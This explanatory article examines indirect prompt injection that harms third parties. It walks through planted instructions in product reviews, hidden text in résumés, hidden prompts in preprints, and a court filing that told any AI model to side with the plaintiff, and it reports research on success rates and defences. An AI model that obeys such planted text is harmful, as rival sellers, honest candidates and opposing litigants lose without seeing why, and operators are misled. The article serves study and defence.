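# Indirect prompt injection used to harm third parties

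## How planted text can steer an AI system

Indirect prompt injection manipulates an AI system by planting text where the system will later read it, such as in a product review, résumé, web page or email. If it works, the system acts on the planted text instead of doing what its owner or user asked. Most research concerns harm to that owner or user, such as stolen files or unwanted purchases. But the attack can also harm people with no connection to the system, such as a job candidate whom a screening tool rejects because of something another applicant wrote, or a seller whom a shopping assistant wrongly describes as dishonest. In *Who Pays the Price?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the existing tests of prompt injection and found none that records who is harmed.

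These AI systems are built on large language models (LLMs), programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting which word or word fragment is likely to come next. Companies now build LLMs into pipelines, chains of automated steps in which a model reads outside material and passes on a score, summary, decision or action. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) describes systems ranging from browsers that navigate pages by themselves and chatbots that search the web to small custom programs that extract product data from shop listings or watch a page for changes.

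### One stream of text

A model in a pipeline usually receives material from several sources. The operator, the organisation that runs the pipeline, writes standing instructions. The user, the person the system is currently working for, makes a request. The pipeline then adds outside material such as reviews, web pages or documents. Software joins all of this into a single sequence before the model processes it.

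OpenAI (2025) documents in detail how messages are joined for its gpt-oss models. Every message has one of five roles. The system and developer roles hold the settings and the operator's instructions. The other three are user, assistant (the model's own output) and tool (whatever an outside program, such as a web browser, has returned). The software writes each message as an opening marker, a header naming the role, the content and a closing marker. It then converts the whole conversation into tokens, the numbered word fragments that a model processes. The role labels become tokens in the same list as the content, so a stranger's web page and the operator's rules reach the model through one channel, perhaps a few hundred tokens apart.

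### From a stored review to a shopper's summary

Take an imaginary shopping site that sells kettles and offers a short comparison of them, which an LLM writes from customer reviews. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, use nearly the same application as one of their ten case studies. It cannot buy anything or change anything. In its simplest design it works like this:

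1. A customer posts a review of the Alder kettle, and the site stores it in a database. At this point it is inert text.
2. A shopper opens the kettle page and asks for a comparison.
3. The site's software fetches the reviews, say forty for each of three kettles, and pastes them below the operator's standing instruction, which asks for the pros and cons of each product.
4. The model processes the whole sequence and generates a summary, one token at a time.
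5. The site shows the summary at the top of the page, under its own name. The shopper reads three sentences instead of 120 reviews.

Suppose one of the Alder reviews contains, after an ordinary remark about the handle, an instruction to the summarising software to describe the rival Birch kettle as slow to boil. The database stores this review like any other, and the software fetches it and pastes it into the model's input. That input now contains two requests, one from the site and one from a reviewer, and the model may act on both. If it does, the shopper reads that customers find the Birch slow, although no customer has said so.

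The attacker is the person who planted the sentence, presumably somebody with a stake in the Alder. The shopping site is the operator and the shopper is the user. The maker of the Birch is the third party. It does not run the summariser, did not ask for the summary and cannot see what went into it. The shopper may still be satisfied, since the Alder may be a decent kettle. Wang and colleagues make the same point about shopping agents, where a planted review can leave the user with an acceptable purchase while competing sellers lose. A satisfied shopper has no reason to complain, so the operator may never learn that anything went wrong.

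How much a planted sentence can affect depends on how the operator has built the pipeline. In the kettle example, all the reviews share one prompt, so a review of one product can affect the description of another. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a stricter design in which the model processes each review separately, so an injection in one review can't affect how the model processes the others.

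Real summarisers can also have more stages. Apple says its system for summarising App Store reviews first filters out spam, profanity and fraud. A language model then breaks each review into short statements on a single topic, and another gives the topics standard names. The system selects popular topics and representative statements, checking them against the app's overall ratings, and a third model writes a paragraph of 100 to 300 characters. To affect the summary, a sentence planted in a review would have to be selected over other reviewers' statements and keep its meaning through several rounds of rewriting. Apple also summarises each app separately, so a review of one app should not affect a rival's summary. Human raters assessed thousands of sample summaries during development, but this is a better check on typical quality than on the rare summary that somebody has deliberately tried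 to distort.

### Why a model cannot dependably tell data from commands

Prompt injection is named after an older attack, SQL injection. SQL is the language software uses to query a database. A carelessly written program builds its query by pasting whatever a visitor typed, such as a username, into a line of SQL. A visitor who types SQL instead of a name can then get the database to run it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command with a placeholder and the visitor's text separately, as a value. The database engine never interprets that text as a command, whatever it contains.

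*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that comparing the two misleads people who know SQL injection. SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites, because better defaults enforced a separation between instructions and data that databases already supported. A language model has no such separation to enforce. In the article's words, "there is only ever 'next token'". The model computes each new token from everything that precedes it, so an instruction and a review both affect the result. A database can store a username without its meaning affecting what the database does next, but a review's meaning has to affect the summary, or the summary would be worthless.

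Role labels do not solve this problem, because models identify the role of a passage largely by how it reads, as Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They trained classifiers to detect, from a model's internal activity, which role the model was attributing to each token. They used identical web text under different labels, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the labels. They then applied the classifiers to a short conversation about gardening. With the correct labels, passages of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning with an average probability of 85 per cent. The figure was 83 per cent with every label removed and 85 per cent with the whole conversation relabelled as the user's words.

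That close study covers one model, gpt-oss-20b, though the researchers report similar results for others. They also found a steep correlation between the confusion and the success of attacks. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded 2 per cent of the time where the classifiers showed least confusion and 70 per cent where they showed most.

Language models separate instructions from data to varying degrees, which researchers can measure. *ASIDE* (2025), which proposes building this separation into the model's architecture, tests it with 9,160 pairs of an instruction and some data. The experimenters insert an unrelated extra instruction into one part or the other. A model scores well if it follows the extra instruction in the instruction part and ignores it in the data part. A database with parameterised queries would pass such a test by design, but researchers have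 to measure the score again for each new language model.

OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes training models to rank system messages above the developer's, the developer's above the user's, and all three above tool output. The extra training made a small model more resistant to planted instructions. However, it only strengthens the model's preference for higher-ranked messages. As Rijo explains in *Explaining prompt injection* (2026), ranking messages does not separate them, and the model still receives all the text in one stream.

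So a model that has ignored many planted instructions may still follow the next one. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever prevent these attacks completely. That is a judgement about present designs rather than a proven result, and work like *ASIDE* tries to change those designs. For now, the article recommends treating an LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone without its authority tricks into using that authority for them. The kettle summariser's only authority is the shopping site's good name, but that is enough to take some sales away from the maker of the Birch.

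### Direct and indirect injection

In September 2022 Riley Goodside, a data scientist, posted examples in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, was given a text to translate but followed a command inside it instead. The next day the software developer Simon Willison wrote about them in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022), where he proposed the name "prompt injection" and compared the attack to SQL injection. A Twitter user had already used the phrase that May, and the company Preamble had privately reported the flaw to OpenAI as "command injection" the same month, but Willison's article popularized the name.

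Willison at first hoped to prevent prompt injection with a version of the parameterised query that would keep instructions and data in separate slots. Four days later, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), Willison admitted to having no idea how to beat the attack reliably. By April 2023, Willison had added a note to the original article saying that the two-slot solution was "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the architectures of the time.

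Goodside's examples were direct prompt injection, in which the attacker types into the system. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker writes something that the system later fetches while working for somebody else. Some researchers, including Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, use one name for both. The difference matters for third parties because an indirect attacker can affect what the system tells many other people, and needs only a place to publish, such as a review form or a job application. A direct attacker needs access to the system and usually wants to extract a secret or get round a rule.

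Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (February 2023). They tested it on applications they had built around OpenAI's models and on Microsoft's search chatbot, Bing Chat. For the Bing Chat tests, they used pages on their own machines to avoid releasing planted text to the public. The planted instructions steered the models, in most cases for the rest of the conversation. These demonstrations show that such attacks can work, but not how often they will. Most of the threats they list harm users, including fraud, data theft and malware. One entry, "manipulated content", comes closer to harming third parties, because a model might misreport documents or emails that other people had written, or hide a particular source altogether. They also warned about automated pipelines that "work with little oversight".

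Such pipelines were mostly still to come in 2023, when the typical target was a person using a chatbot, who could at least doubt the answer. Since then, developers have given models tools, which are programs a model can call to search, send, book or pay. An agent is a system that uses tools to carry out a task with several steps. Rijo reports that in July 2026 Google released an agent that books travel and fills in forms without supervision. According to Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, an attack may not need a user's request to trigger it.

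Some assistants now also volunteer advice. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, tested assistants of this kind on choices among three products. The attacker controlled only the text attached to its own product and knew nothing about the user. The planted text still led the assistant to promote that product, connect it with the user's private circumstances and offer help with adopting it. Simulated users accepted the product more often than with neutral text in all 18 combinations of assistant environment and user model. Real people might be harder to persuade. The makers of the other two products are third parties here, and they would have little chance of finding out why users chose the attacker's product.

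### Instructions and false data

The planted sentence in the kettle review was an instruction. The attacker could have posted a plain lie instead, a review claiming that the Birch leaks, and a summariser that took the review at face value would have passed the claim on. Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, argues that security research has neglected this second route, and sorts attacks by both distinctions at once. Applied to the shopping site, the scheme looks like this:

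| | The attacker uses the system directly | The attacker plants text in outside material |
|---|---|---|
| **Instruction** | A user orders the chatbot to drop the operator's rules | A review tells the summariser to run down a rival (indirect prompt injection) |
| **False or misleading information** | A user talks the chatbot round with an invented story | A review falsely reports that a rival's kettle leaks (an "attack by content") |

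Planted instructions and misleading content can occur separately. In the study of assistants that volunteer advice, the attack used only instructions and left every fact about the products unchanged. Schlichtkrull tested misleading documents that needed no instructions to have an effect. In 60 invented scenarios, 19 models had to decide whether a search result belonged in a summary for a user. Even the most cautious model let through more than 60 per cent of the documents. The models at first had nothing to check the documents against, and they became far more selective when given a fact-check or a warning about the source. This suggests that they accept documents too readily by default, rather than that they are unable to judge them.

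The difference affects who can notice the attack. A moderator who sees a review giving orders to software can tell at once that something is wrong, because no shopper has a use for such a sentence. A false report of a leak looks like any other complaint, and the moderator would have to find out about the kettle to judge it. Defences that search for hidden commands also miss the false report, because it contains none. False reports can mislead human readers too, and dishonest sellers were posting them long before language models existed, while planted instructions are newer because they work only when a machine reads them.

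Text that aims to influence a model is not always an attack. Schlichtkrull points out that an agent looking for cheap flights should respond to an airline that truthfully offers them. A false offer may use exactly the same wording.

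## What counts as harm to a third party

The maker of the Birch kettle lost sales because of a sentence that somebody planted in a review of a rival product. Three conditions make this a case of harm to a third party:

1. Somebody planted text where an AI system would read it.
2. The system behaved differently because of that text.
3. The person or firm that bears the loss is neither the system's operator nor its user.

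Researchers can check the second condition by running a system with and without the planted text. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues did this for 90 tasks at Amazon in *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026). An employer could do the same with a suspicious résumé. If the software ranks the applicant first either way, the planted text harmed nobody, whatever its author intended.

The first condition needs a limit. Where software ranks job applicants, even an honest résumé is text meant to change what an AI system does. A strong one pushes weaker candidates down, but nobody would call that an attack. Zhang and colleagues count outside text as an injection when it is meant to influence a decision over which its source has no authority. In one of their cases, a buyer on a marketplace disputes a damaged item. The platform's order record sets the refund at $899.99, but the buyer's evidence gives it as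 $1,074.99. The buyer can describe the damage but has no say over the amount, so the claim is an injection even when it reads as a plain statement of fact. Similarly, an applicant has the authority to state where she has worked, but not to decide how applicants are ranked.

Applying this boundary takes some judgement. Two annotators checked 111 draft cases and agreed on the authority condition in 84.7 per cent of them, compared with 92.8 and 98.2 per cent for the study's other two conditions. The researchers had also stated the boundary in each task, which employers and shopping sites seldom do.

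Zhang and colleagues call a lie misinformation, and leave it out, if it concerns something its author has authority over, such as an applicant's own degree. But a rival who loses a job to an invented degree is no better off than one who loses it to a hidden command. A definition based on the victim's loss therefore has to include lies written for the system to pick up.

### Sabotage and self-promotion

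The three conditions require that the attacker meant to influence the system, but not that they meant to hurt the victim. Intent to hurt distinguishes sabotage, which targets a chosen victim, from self-promotion, which aims only to raise the attacker's own standing.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe applications in which injected text can promote one party or harm others. Text planted in a product review may boost one product or discredit others, and a résumé may praise its author or tell the software to disregard people who worked for a certain company. The attacker's aim also affects which defences work. Processing each résumé separately stops an applicant's text from lowering rivals' scores. The text can still raise the applicant's own score, which can push out an honest applicant if there are only five interview places.

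### Five borderline cases

| Case | Planted text? | Did it change the output? | Is the loser a third party? | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden boast pushes an honest rival off a shortlist | Yes | Yes | Yes | Self-promotion |
| An assistant repeats false claims from an ordinary web page | Only if the author wrote them for AI systems | Yes | Depends on the claim | Either |
| A model invents an accusation unprompted | No | No | Yes | None |
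| A job advert contains a trap for applicants' bots | Yes | Yes | No, the applicant is the bot's user | Screening |
| An agent pays the wrong person | Yes | Yes | Usually not | Theft |

The hidden boast meets all three conditions, although its author may never have thought about the rival. The rival lost the place to a trick rather than through normal competition, much as a student can lose a prize to someone who cheated in the exam. The victim is hard to identify because it is whoever would otherwise have taken the last available place, and finding that person means rerunning the ranking without the boast.

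False claims on ordinary pages are harder to classify. Thomas Germain, a BBC reporter, put a page on his own website about the technology journalists who are best at eating hot dogs. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini then credited him with this skill. Germain wrote the page for AI systems to find, so the text was planted, but it is hard to name anyone it harmed. Competitors more obviously lose when a company publishes its own list of the "best" products. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain described a study of questions about the best product of some kind. In about 44 per cent of cases, ChatGPT cited a company's blog post that ranked the company first, above its competitors. Some of these companies presumably wrote for human readers too.

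The position paper *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2026) excludes misleading content that could also fool a person, such as extra praise for the second-best headphones. This makes sense for engineers, since redesigning an agent will not correct false web pages. The exclusion is less helpful to a firm that an assistant has slandered. A false rumour written only for human readers fails the first condition, even if an assistant later repeats it and does just as much damage. In practice, the firm would struggle to prove the author's purpose, since a false sentence about a product could have been meant for people or for assistants.

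An AI system can make false statements about someone even when nobody has planted text for it to read. In July 2026 Google failed to end a lawsuit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, treats the case as one of hallucination, meaning that the model made the statements up. The author James Keene is suing over Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that appear with search results. Keene alleges, but has not yet proved, that Google described him as serving a life sentence and cited Wikipedia, although the Wikipedia article said no such thing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). Both men are third parties, but their cases do not meet the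 first two conditions. Outsiders may struggle to tell hallucination from sabotage, because they can read the page that an answer cites but only the operator can find out what else the system read.

The trap in a job advert fails the third condition. Suppose an employer adds a line that it expects only bots to follow, then discards every application that follows it. The bot's behaviour changes and an applicant loses, but that applicant is the bot's user. The employer also has authority over how people apply, so this may not count as an attack by Zhang and colleagues' standard. A conscientious person who followed the line would also be rejected, but in that case no AI system would have gone wrong.

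An agent that pays the wrong person usually harms the user or employer it acts for, rather than a third party. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an assistant to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a payment request, which the assistant passes to a finance agent without mentioning that its own permission was read-only. The finance agent pays, and the user or the employer loses the money. The genuine supplier may have to wait, but is still owed payment.

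The answer changes if the money belongs to somebody else. In the inflated refund, the buyer gains $175. If the marketplace takes refunds from the seller, the seller loses that money despite neither running the dispute system nor setting it to work. Zhang and colleagues score an attack by whether the wrong refund goes through, regardless of who funds it.

### The confused deputy

The idea of a confused deputy comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, which Hardy calls "a nearly true story". Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, had a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. The compiler had permission to write to its own directory, where it kept statistics. The same directory held the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The user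 didn't have permission to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, so the billing information was lost. The compiler was acting on both the user's authority and its own, and had no way to keep them separate.

The kettle summariser lets a reviewer use the shopping site's name in much the same way. Hardy points out that the code for the debugging output was correct when it was written and became dangerous only when the compiler gained its extra permission. A summariser can likewise be safe while it processes only the site's own product descriptions, but become a risk when the operator adds customer reviews.

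Surapani and colleagues list three differences between Hardy's compiler and an AI agent. The agent's decisions are probabilistic and depend on its prompt. Its authority comes from several people, organisations and programs. The attacker's request arrives inside a document or an email, whereas Hardy's user gave an explicit command. David C adds that engineers can repair a classical confused deputy. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it, so that users could direct output only to files for which they held such a reference. Nobody has found an equivalent for the sentences in a review that an agent reads.

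Some security researchers also use the term more narrowly. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) reserves it for a logged-in user who gets an agent to fetch something they have no permission to see, such as every employee's salary. The author of a planted review is not a user of the summariser, so that definition excludes the kettle case.

The most important difference from the Tymshare case is that the victim is a third party, not the deputy's operator. Tymshare both ran the compiler and owned the billing file. Access controls protect a file by letting its owner decide who may change it. They don't protect the Birch's reputation or a candidate's place on a shortlist, because neither is a file on the operator's system. The summariser has permission to write about the Birch, so it breaks no access rule by calling the kettle slow. Zhang and colleagues found something similar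 when they tested a defence that limits which tools an agent may call and how. Attacks succeeded 15.4 per cent of the time with the defence and 17.0 per cent without it, because they mostly used tools that the task needed anyway.

The comparison still suggests a useful rule, which David C takes from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Someone reviewing the Alder is entitled to comment on the Alder, so a model reading that review should be able to affect only what the site shows about the Alder. Wang and colleagues, in their study of assistants that volunteer advice, likewise argue that a seller's permission to publish content about a product does not include authority to direct the customer's assistant. The rule would protect the Birch, but only the shopping site can apply it.

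### Why outsiders are worse off than users

Prompt injection also harms users, who often fail to notice. The argument that third parties are worse off than users depends on four premises, some stronger than others.

Third parties usually have no contract with the AI system's operator. A user has usually accepted terms of service or paid for something, and can cancel, ask for a refund or sue for breach. A job candidate normally has no agreement with the firm that supplies the screening software, and a kettle maker that sells through wholesalers has none with the shopping site. Marketplace sellers are an exception, though the operator usually drafts their contract.

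Third parties also cannot see the logs. David C advises operators to record enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including everything that enters and leaves the model, but these records stay with the operator. Users may not do much better in practice, though they at least see the agent's final response and can sometimes get a log. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that people tend to see only the final response, and that the logs are too long and complex to check effectively. In their public competition, 464 people attacked 13 models, and 8,648 of about 272,000 attempts succeeded. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the final response gave no sign of it. The competition used only actions that were clearly undesirable for the user, so it did not measure how often attacks succeed when they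 harm someone else and leave the user content.

Showing users more evidence may not help the victim. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider making a summariser cite a review for every advantage and drawback it lists. A shopper could then check the praise for the recommended kettle, but couldn't tell from the citations why the system passed over another one. The researchers warn that attempts to discredit a product may go unnoticed. Even a victim who can see that something is wrong may not know whom to contact. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a misconfigured agent that sends a service millions of queries an hour. The service's owner sees the traffic but can't identify the account behind it, and would have the same problem if planted text had misdirected the agent.

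Whether victims learn of the decision depends on how public it is. AI Overviews are public, so Keene can search for his name and read the result. A rejected candidate may get a form letter or nothing, and a private assistant's advice to a shopper leaves no trace that the Birch's maker could find.

The last premise, that third parties cannot install a defence, is the strongest. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes several protections, all for users: the agent asks for confirmation before a purchase, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites, and can browse without being logged in. The "third-party" in the article is the attacker. In one example, a flat-hunter's assistant recommends a listing because of text planted in it, and the only loss mentioned is that the user gets a less suitable flat. The landlords of the better flats also lose a tenant, and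 a confirmation step wouldn't help them if the user was happy to confirm.

Outsiders can complain. Keene says he told Google that the statements were wrong, and he alleges that false ones continued until at least late September 2026, about sixteen months after the earliest in his complaint. Surapani and colleagues argue that people should be able to contest an agent's consequential actions afterwards, and that few documented deployments reliably allow such actions to be traced, limited and contested. But they give the right to contest to the people whose requests or data the system is working with, which might include a candidate whose résumé the software has read but would not include the maker of the Birch.

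### Whether reputation and law already protect outsiders

One objection is that operators already have good reasons to protect outsiders, because mistakes lose them customers and lead to lawsuits. Piet and colleagues rely on part of this argument when they treat website owners as trustworthy, because owners who attacked their own users would damage their reputation. This is a good reason to expect that operators won't plant text themselves, but a weaker reason to expect them to spend money protecting people who aren't their customers. Reputation protects outsiders most when customers are harmed too. An employer wants the best candidate, so it would probably drop screening software that a boast could fool, if it found out. But a shopper who gets a decent kettle has no reason to blame the site, even if an injection took the sale from another seller.

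The law puts some pressure on operators as well. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses pay when their chatbots invent answers that sound like company policy. But the people misled by a false policy are mostly customers. The Starbuck and Keene lawsuits are better evidence for the objection, because both men are outsiders and judges have let their suits go ahead, Keene's in part. These rulings are early, though, and both men can point to specific statements about themselves. A candidate whom the software ranked sixth instead of fifth has no such statement to show a court, and probably doesn't know there was a ranking.

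## Candidates, authors and litigants who lose a decision

Job applicants, academic authors and litigants all submit documents for someone to judge. If an AI system does some of the reading, the person with the most to gain from the decision has written part of its input. When that person cheats, someone else usually loses, because a shortlist has a fixed number of places and a lawsuit has an opposing party.

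### Hidden text in real résumés

The largest count of how often applicants try this comes from hireEZ, a company that sells recruitment software. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the Amazon researchers led by another Zhang, examined 196,682 real résumés with personal details removed. Between July 2024 and November 2025, about 83,000 of these passed through a hireEZ product that matches applicants to jobs. The other 113,000 came from applicant tracking systems, the databases employers use to store and sort applications, and went back to July 2019.

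Their detector used simple rules to find text that software could extract but a human reader would probably not see. An LLM then judged whether each passage was an attempt to manipulate screening or a harmless accident, such as a fragment left over from converting a file. The detector flagged 2,030 résumés, 1.19 per cent of the first set and 0.91 per cent of the second.

The researchers call these figures conservative lower bounds because the detector may have missed some hidden text. But hand-checked samples suggest that about one in seven flagged résumés was a false alarm, which would lower the rate in the first set to about 1.0 per cent. The researchers also checked 100 résumés that two detectors had passed as clean and found no hidden text. A sample of that size can't rule out a miss rate of 2 or 3 per cent, which would be larger than the rate they reported. One per cent is therefore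 a reasonable estimate, though the true rate could be higher or lower.

In more than 90 per cent of the flagged résumés, the hidden text contained no instructions, only material that could make the applicant look better qualified, such as lists of skills, invented experience or requirements copied from the job advert. Instructions appeared in 9.5 per cent of the flagged résumés in the first set and 4.3 per cent in the second. That comes to about 140 résumés, or one in 1,400 of the whole collection.

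Applicants were hiding text before employers used LLMs for screening. The share of tracking-system résumés with hidden text stayed between 0.6 and 0.8 per cent from 2019 to 2023, and for much of that time applicants were presumably targeting software that searched for keywords. The rate rose to about 1.2 per cent in 2024, then fell to 0.67 per cent in the second half of 2025. The paper's abstract describes a noticeable increase over the past one to two years. This matches the estimated number of such résumés in the first set, which kept growing because more people applied. However, the rate fell in both sets. The researchers suspect that applicants have become more worried about being caught.

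Nobody knows how many of these attempts worked. The study measured how often people plant text, but its data included no hiring decisions, and the researchers chose not to test the attacks on live screening systems to avoid harming real applicants.

### What an injected résumé gains, and who pays

Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) used invented résumés to gauge the effect in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*. They asked two models to rank ten candidates for an IT support job. In one pool, all ten had five years' experience. In the other, five had ten years and five had five years. The researchers added one sentence to one résumé and counted how many places that résumé rose. The sentence either praised the candidate or ordered the model to favour them, but added no qualifications.

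| Who injects | Model | Places gained with praise | Places gained with an order |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten equal candidates | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| A stronger candidate in the mixed pool | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| A weaker candidate in the mixed pool | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.0 | 6.5 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 0.0 | 2.6 |

Ten equal candidates start at an average rank of 5.5, so a gain of 4.2 places moves a résumé almost to the top. GPT-4o-mini mostly ignored the praise but often followed the instruction.

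The result for weaker candidates is the most troubling. The average starting rank of the five weaker candidates can be no lower than eighth, so a gain of 6.5 places puts the injecting candidate above nearly all of the five stronger ones. Baxi and colleagues write that injection "occasionally" lets weaker candidates outrank stronger ones, which seems too mild for DeepSeek-V3.2 when the planted sentence was an order.

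The advantage shrinks as more candidates inject prompts. When DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked ten equal candidates, the advantage approached zero once about eight of them had injected prompts, because they were competing with one another for the same top places.

The researchers did not model the effect on candidates who don't inject, but some of it can be calculated. The ranks of ten candidates always add up to 55, so when one candidate gains places, others must lose the same number in total. When one résumé rises by 4.2 places, the other nine fall by about half a place each. When eight candidates inject, each of the remaining two loses, on average, four times as many places as each injector gains, so injection can still hurt those two even when it has become almost worthless to the people using it.

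These numbers come from one job description, small candidate pools and two models, and real candidates differ in far more than years of experience. The numbers are therefore better evidence of when injection helps than of how much it would help in a real hiring round.

### Two injected résumés among 200 applicants

Suppose 200 people apply for a job and the employer's software picks 10 for interview. If 1 per cent of the résumés, or two, contain hidden text, at most two honest candidates lose their places on the shortlist. The number is lower if the software ignores the hidden text, or if either applicant who used it would have earned an interview anyway.

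Two of the 198 honest applicants would lose an interview they deserved. That is up to one in five of those who deserved one, because 1 per cent of the applicants had taken 20 per cent of the places.

Two is also only an average. If injected résumés are spread at random, about 13 per cent of such pools would contain none. By coincidence, about 13 per cent would contain at least one résumé that gives the software instructions.

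The two victims in this example are whoever would have come ninth and tenth, and the people who displaced them probably don't know their names. The calculation can't be used to estimate the risk of a deliberate attack on a named candidate, because the 1 per cent rate counts people promoting themselves and the limit of two victims follows from the number of places those people could take. A saboteur would target a particular person, who could as easily be the best candidate as the tenth best.

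### What defences cost honest applicants

Employers can try to stop injected résumés, but some defences also harm honest applicants. *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (Mu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built from 1,000 LinkedIn profiles and 1,000 job adverts. Models classed each candidate as no match, a potential match or a strong match, and an attack succeeded if it moved the candidate up a class. Some kinds of attack succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time.

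Defensive wording in the model's prompt reduced attacks by 10.1 per cent and increased false rejections by 12.5 per cent. Extra training reduced attacks by 15.4 per cent and increased false rejections by 10.4 per cent. Combining the two reduced attacks by 26.3 per cent. If the increase in false rejections is in percentage points, the defensive wording would wrongly reject one or two of the ten deserving candidates in the example above. Two injected résumés could displace at most two of them, so the defence might harm honest candidates about as much as the attack does.

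Detectors can have the same problem. The hireEZ team tried three general-purpose injection detectors on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained hidden text. Two caught only seven and five of the 100. The third caught 87, but only by flagging nearly every résumé in the collection. Zhang and colleagues got much better results from detectors that compare what software extracts from a résumé with what a person would see. Even these detectors flag some innocent applicants, so it matters whether the employer rejects flagged applicants automatically or has somebody look at their résumés.

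Another approach is to keep the candidate's text separate from the employer's instructions. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) puts the text in a marked block, with instructions to treat it purely as data. On 104 synthetic documents, hidden text manipulated the unprotected screener every time. Filters that removed suspicious text still left 16.7 per cent of attacks effective, while the marked block alone stopped them all.

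The perfect score confirms only that the software put the candidate's text inside the block, because the screener was a simulation that obeyed only text outside it. The test can't show that a real language model would respect that boundary, and the work on role confusion by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell gives good reason to doubt that models always do.

*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested similar protections on four real models, using invented résumés. Without protection, three of the four frequently followed instructions inside a résumé. The paper reports that separating the résumé from the instructions can cut the rate from about 96 per cent to below 6 per cent. However, one model kept following instructions in the résumé under a form of marking that worked well on two others. An employer therefore can't assume that a defence tested on one model will protect applicants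 when the vendor switches to another.

Roy and colleagues also checked whether the models' stated reasons still made sense after an attack. They looked at 2,191 cases in which the model's original decision was the opposite of what the attacker wanted. The attack reversed 93 of those decisions, and in all 93 the justification had a new problem, such as contradicting the résumé or the decision itself. When the decision stayed the same, new problems appeared in only 8 of 2,098 cases. A rejected candidate who asked for an explanation might therefore get a false one, though an auditor who compared it with the résumé might notice.

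### Authors under review

Researchers have tried the same trick on peer reviewers. In July 2025, hidden prompts came to light in academic preprints, which are papers posted online, often before formal review. The prompts were meant for reviewers who let an AI system read the paper for them. The hireEZ team counts the episode among the few real-world incidents known before its own study. Mu and colleagues name peer review and résumé screening as uses of language models that often lack defences.

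Other authors may lose out if a prompt injection manipulates a paper's review. At a conference that accepts a limited number of papers, one that gets in on a manipulated review can push out a better one. The better paper's author would see only their own reviews, which might be fair. At a journal with no fixed limit, it is harder to identify a particular author who has lost out, but readers still get a worse journal.

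### Litigants and their opponents

A lawsuit usually has two sides, so hidden text that helps one side will normally hurt the other. Self-promotion differs very little from sabotage here, because a litigant knows who the opponent is.

Matthew Elliott represented himself in *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, a lawsuit in a Connecticut court alleging privacy violations and discrimination. The clerk refused his request for a default, which is a ruling against a defendant who has failed to respond as the rules require. According to Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026), a motion that Elliott filed on 24 July 2026 contained hidden text telling any AI model to agree with the filing and work towards reversing that refusal. If the court had relied on such a model, the hidden text might have hurt the company's case without the company ever seeing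 it.

The attempt failed because a person read the filings. *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) reports that Judge Walter Spader noticed odd blank areas while reading them on paper. The judge ordered Elliott to explain himself and warned against concealing text. Elliott hid more messages in later filings, including one on the morning of the hearing, though these were jokes rather than instructions.

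Elliott said he had been auditing the court's AI systems. *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026) reports his argument that either the court used no AI and nothing would happen, or it did and the audit would have succeeded. This leaves out the defendant, since in the second case the "audit" could have worked by giving Elliott a ruling at the company's expense.

The judge did not find the explanation credible. The court does not use AI to review filings, so the hidden text had not affected any ruling, but the judge wrote that "the wrong lies in the attempt" (quoted in Berman, 2026, *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*). The judge compared hidden text to a private communication with the court, which is improper because the other side can't answer it. The judge also noted that the opponent's lawyers might have used an AI tool to read the motion.

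On 6 August the judge withdrew Elliott's permission to file electronically. Elliott can still pursue the case, but must file on paper. Bush and Gray say this appears to be the first US decision to impose sanctions for a prompt injection aimed at a court.

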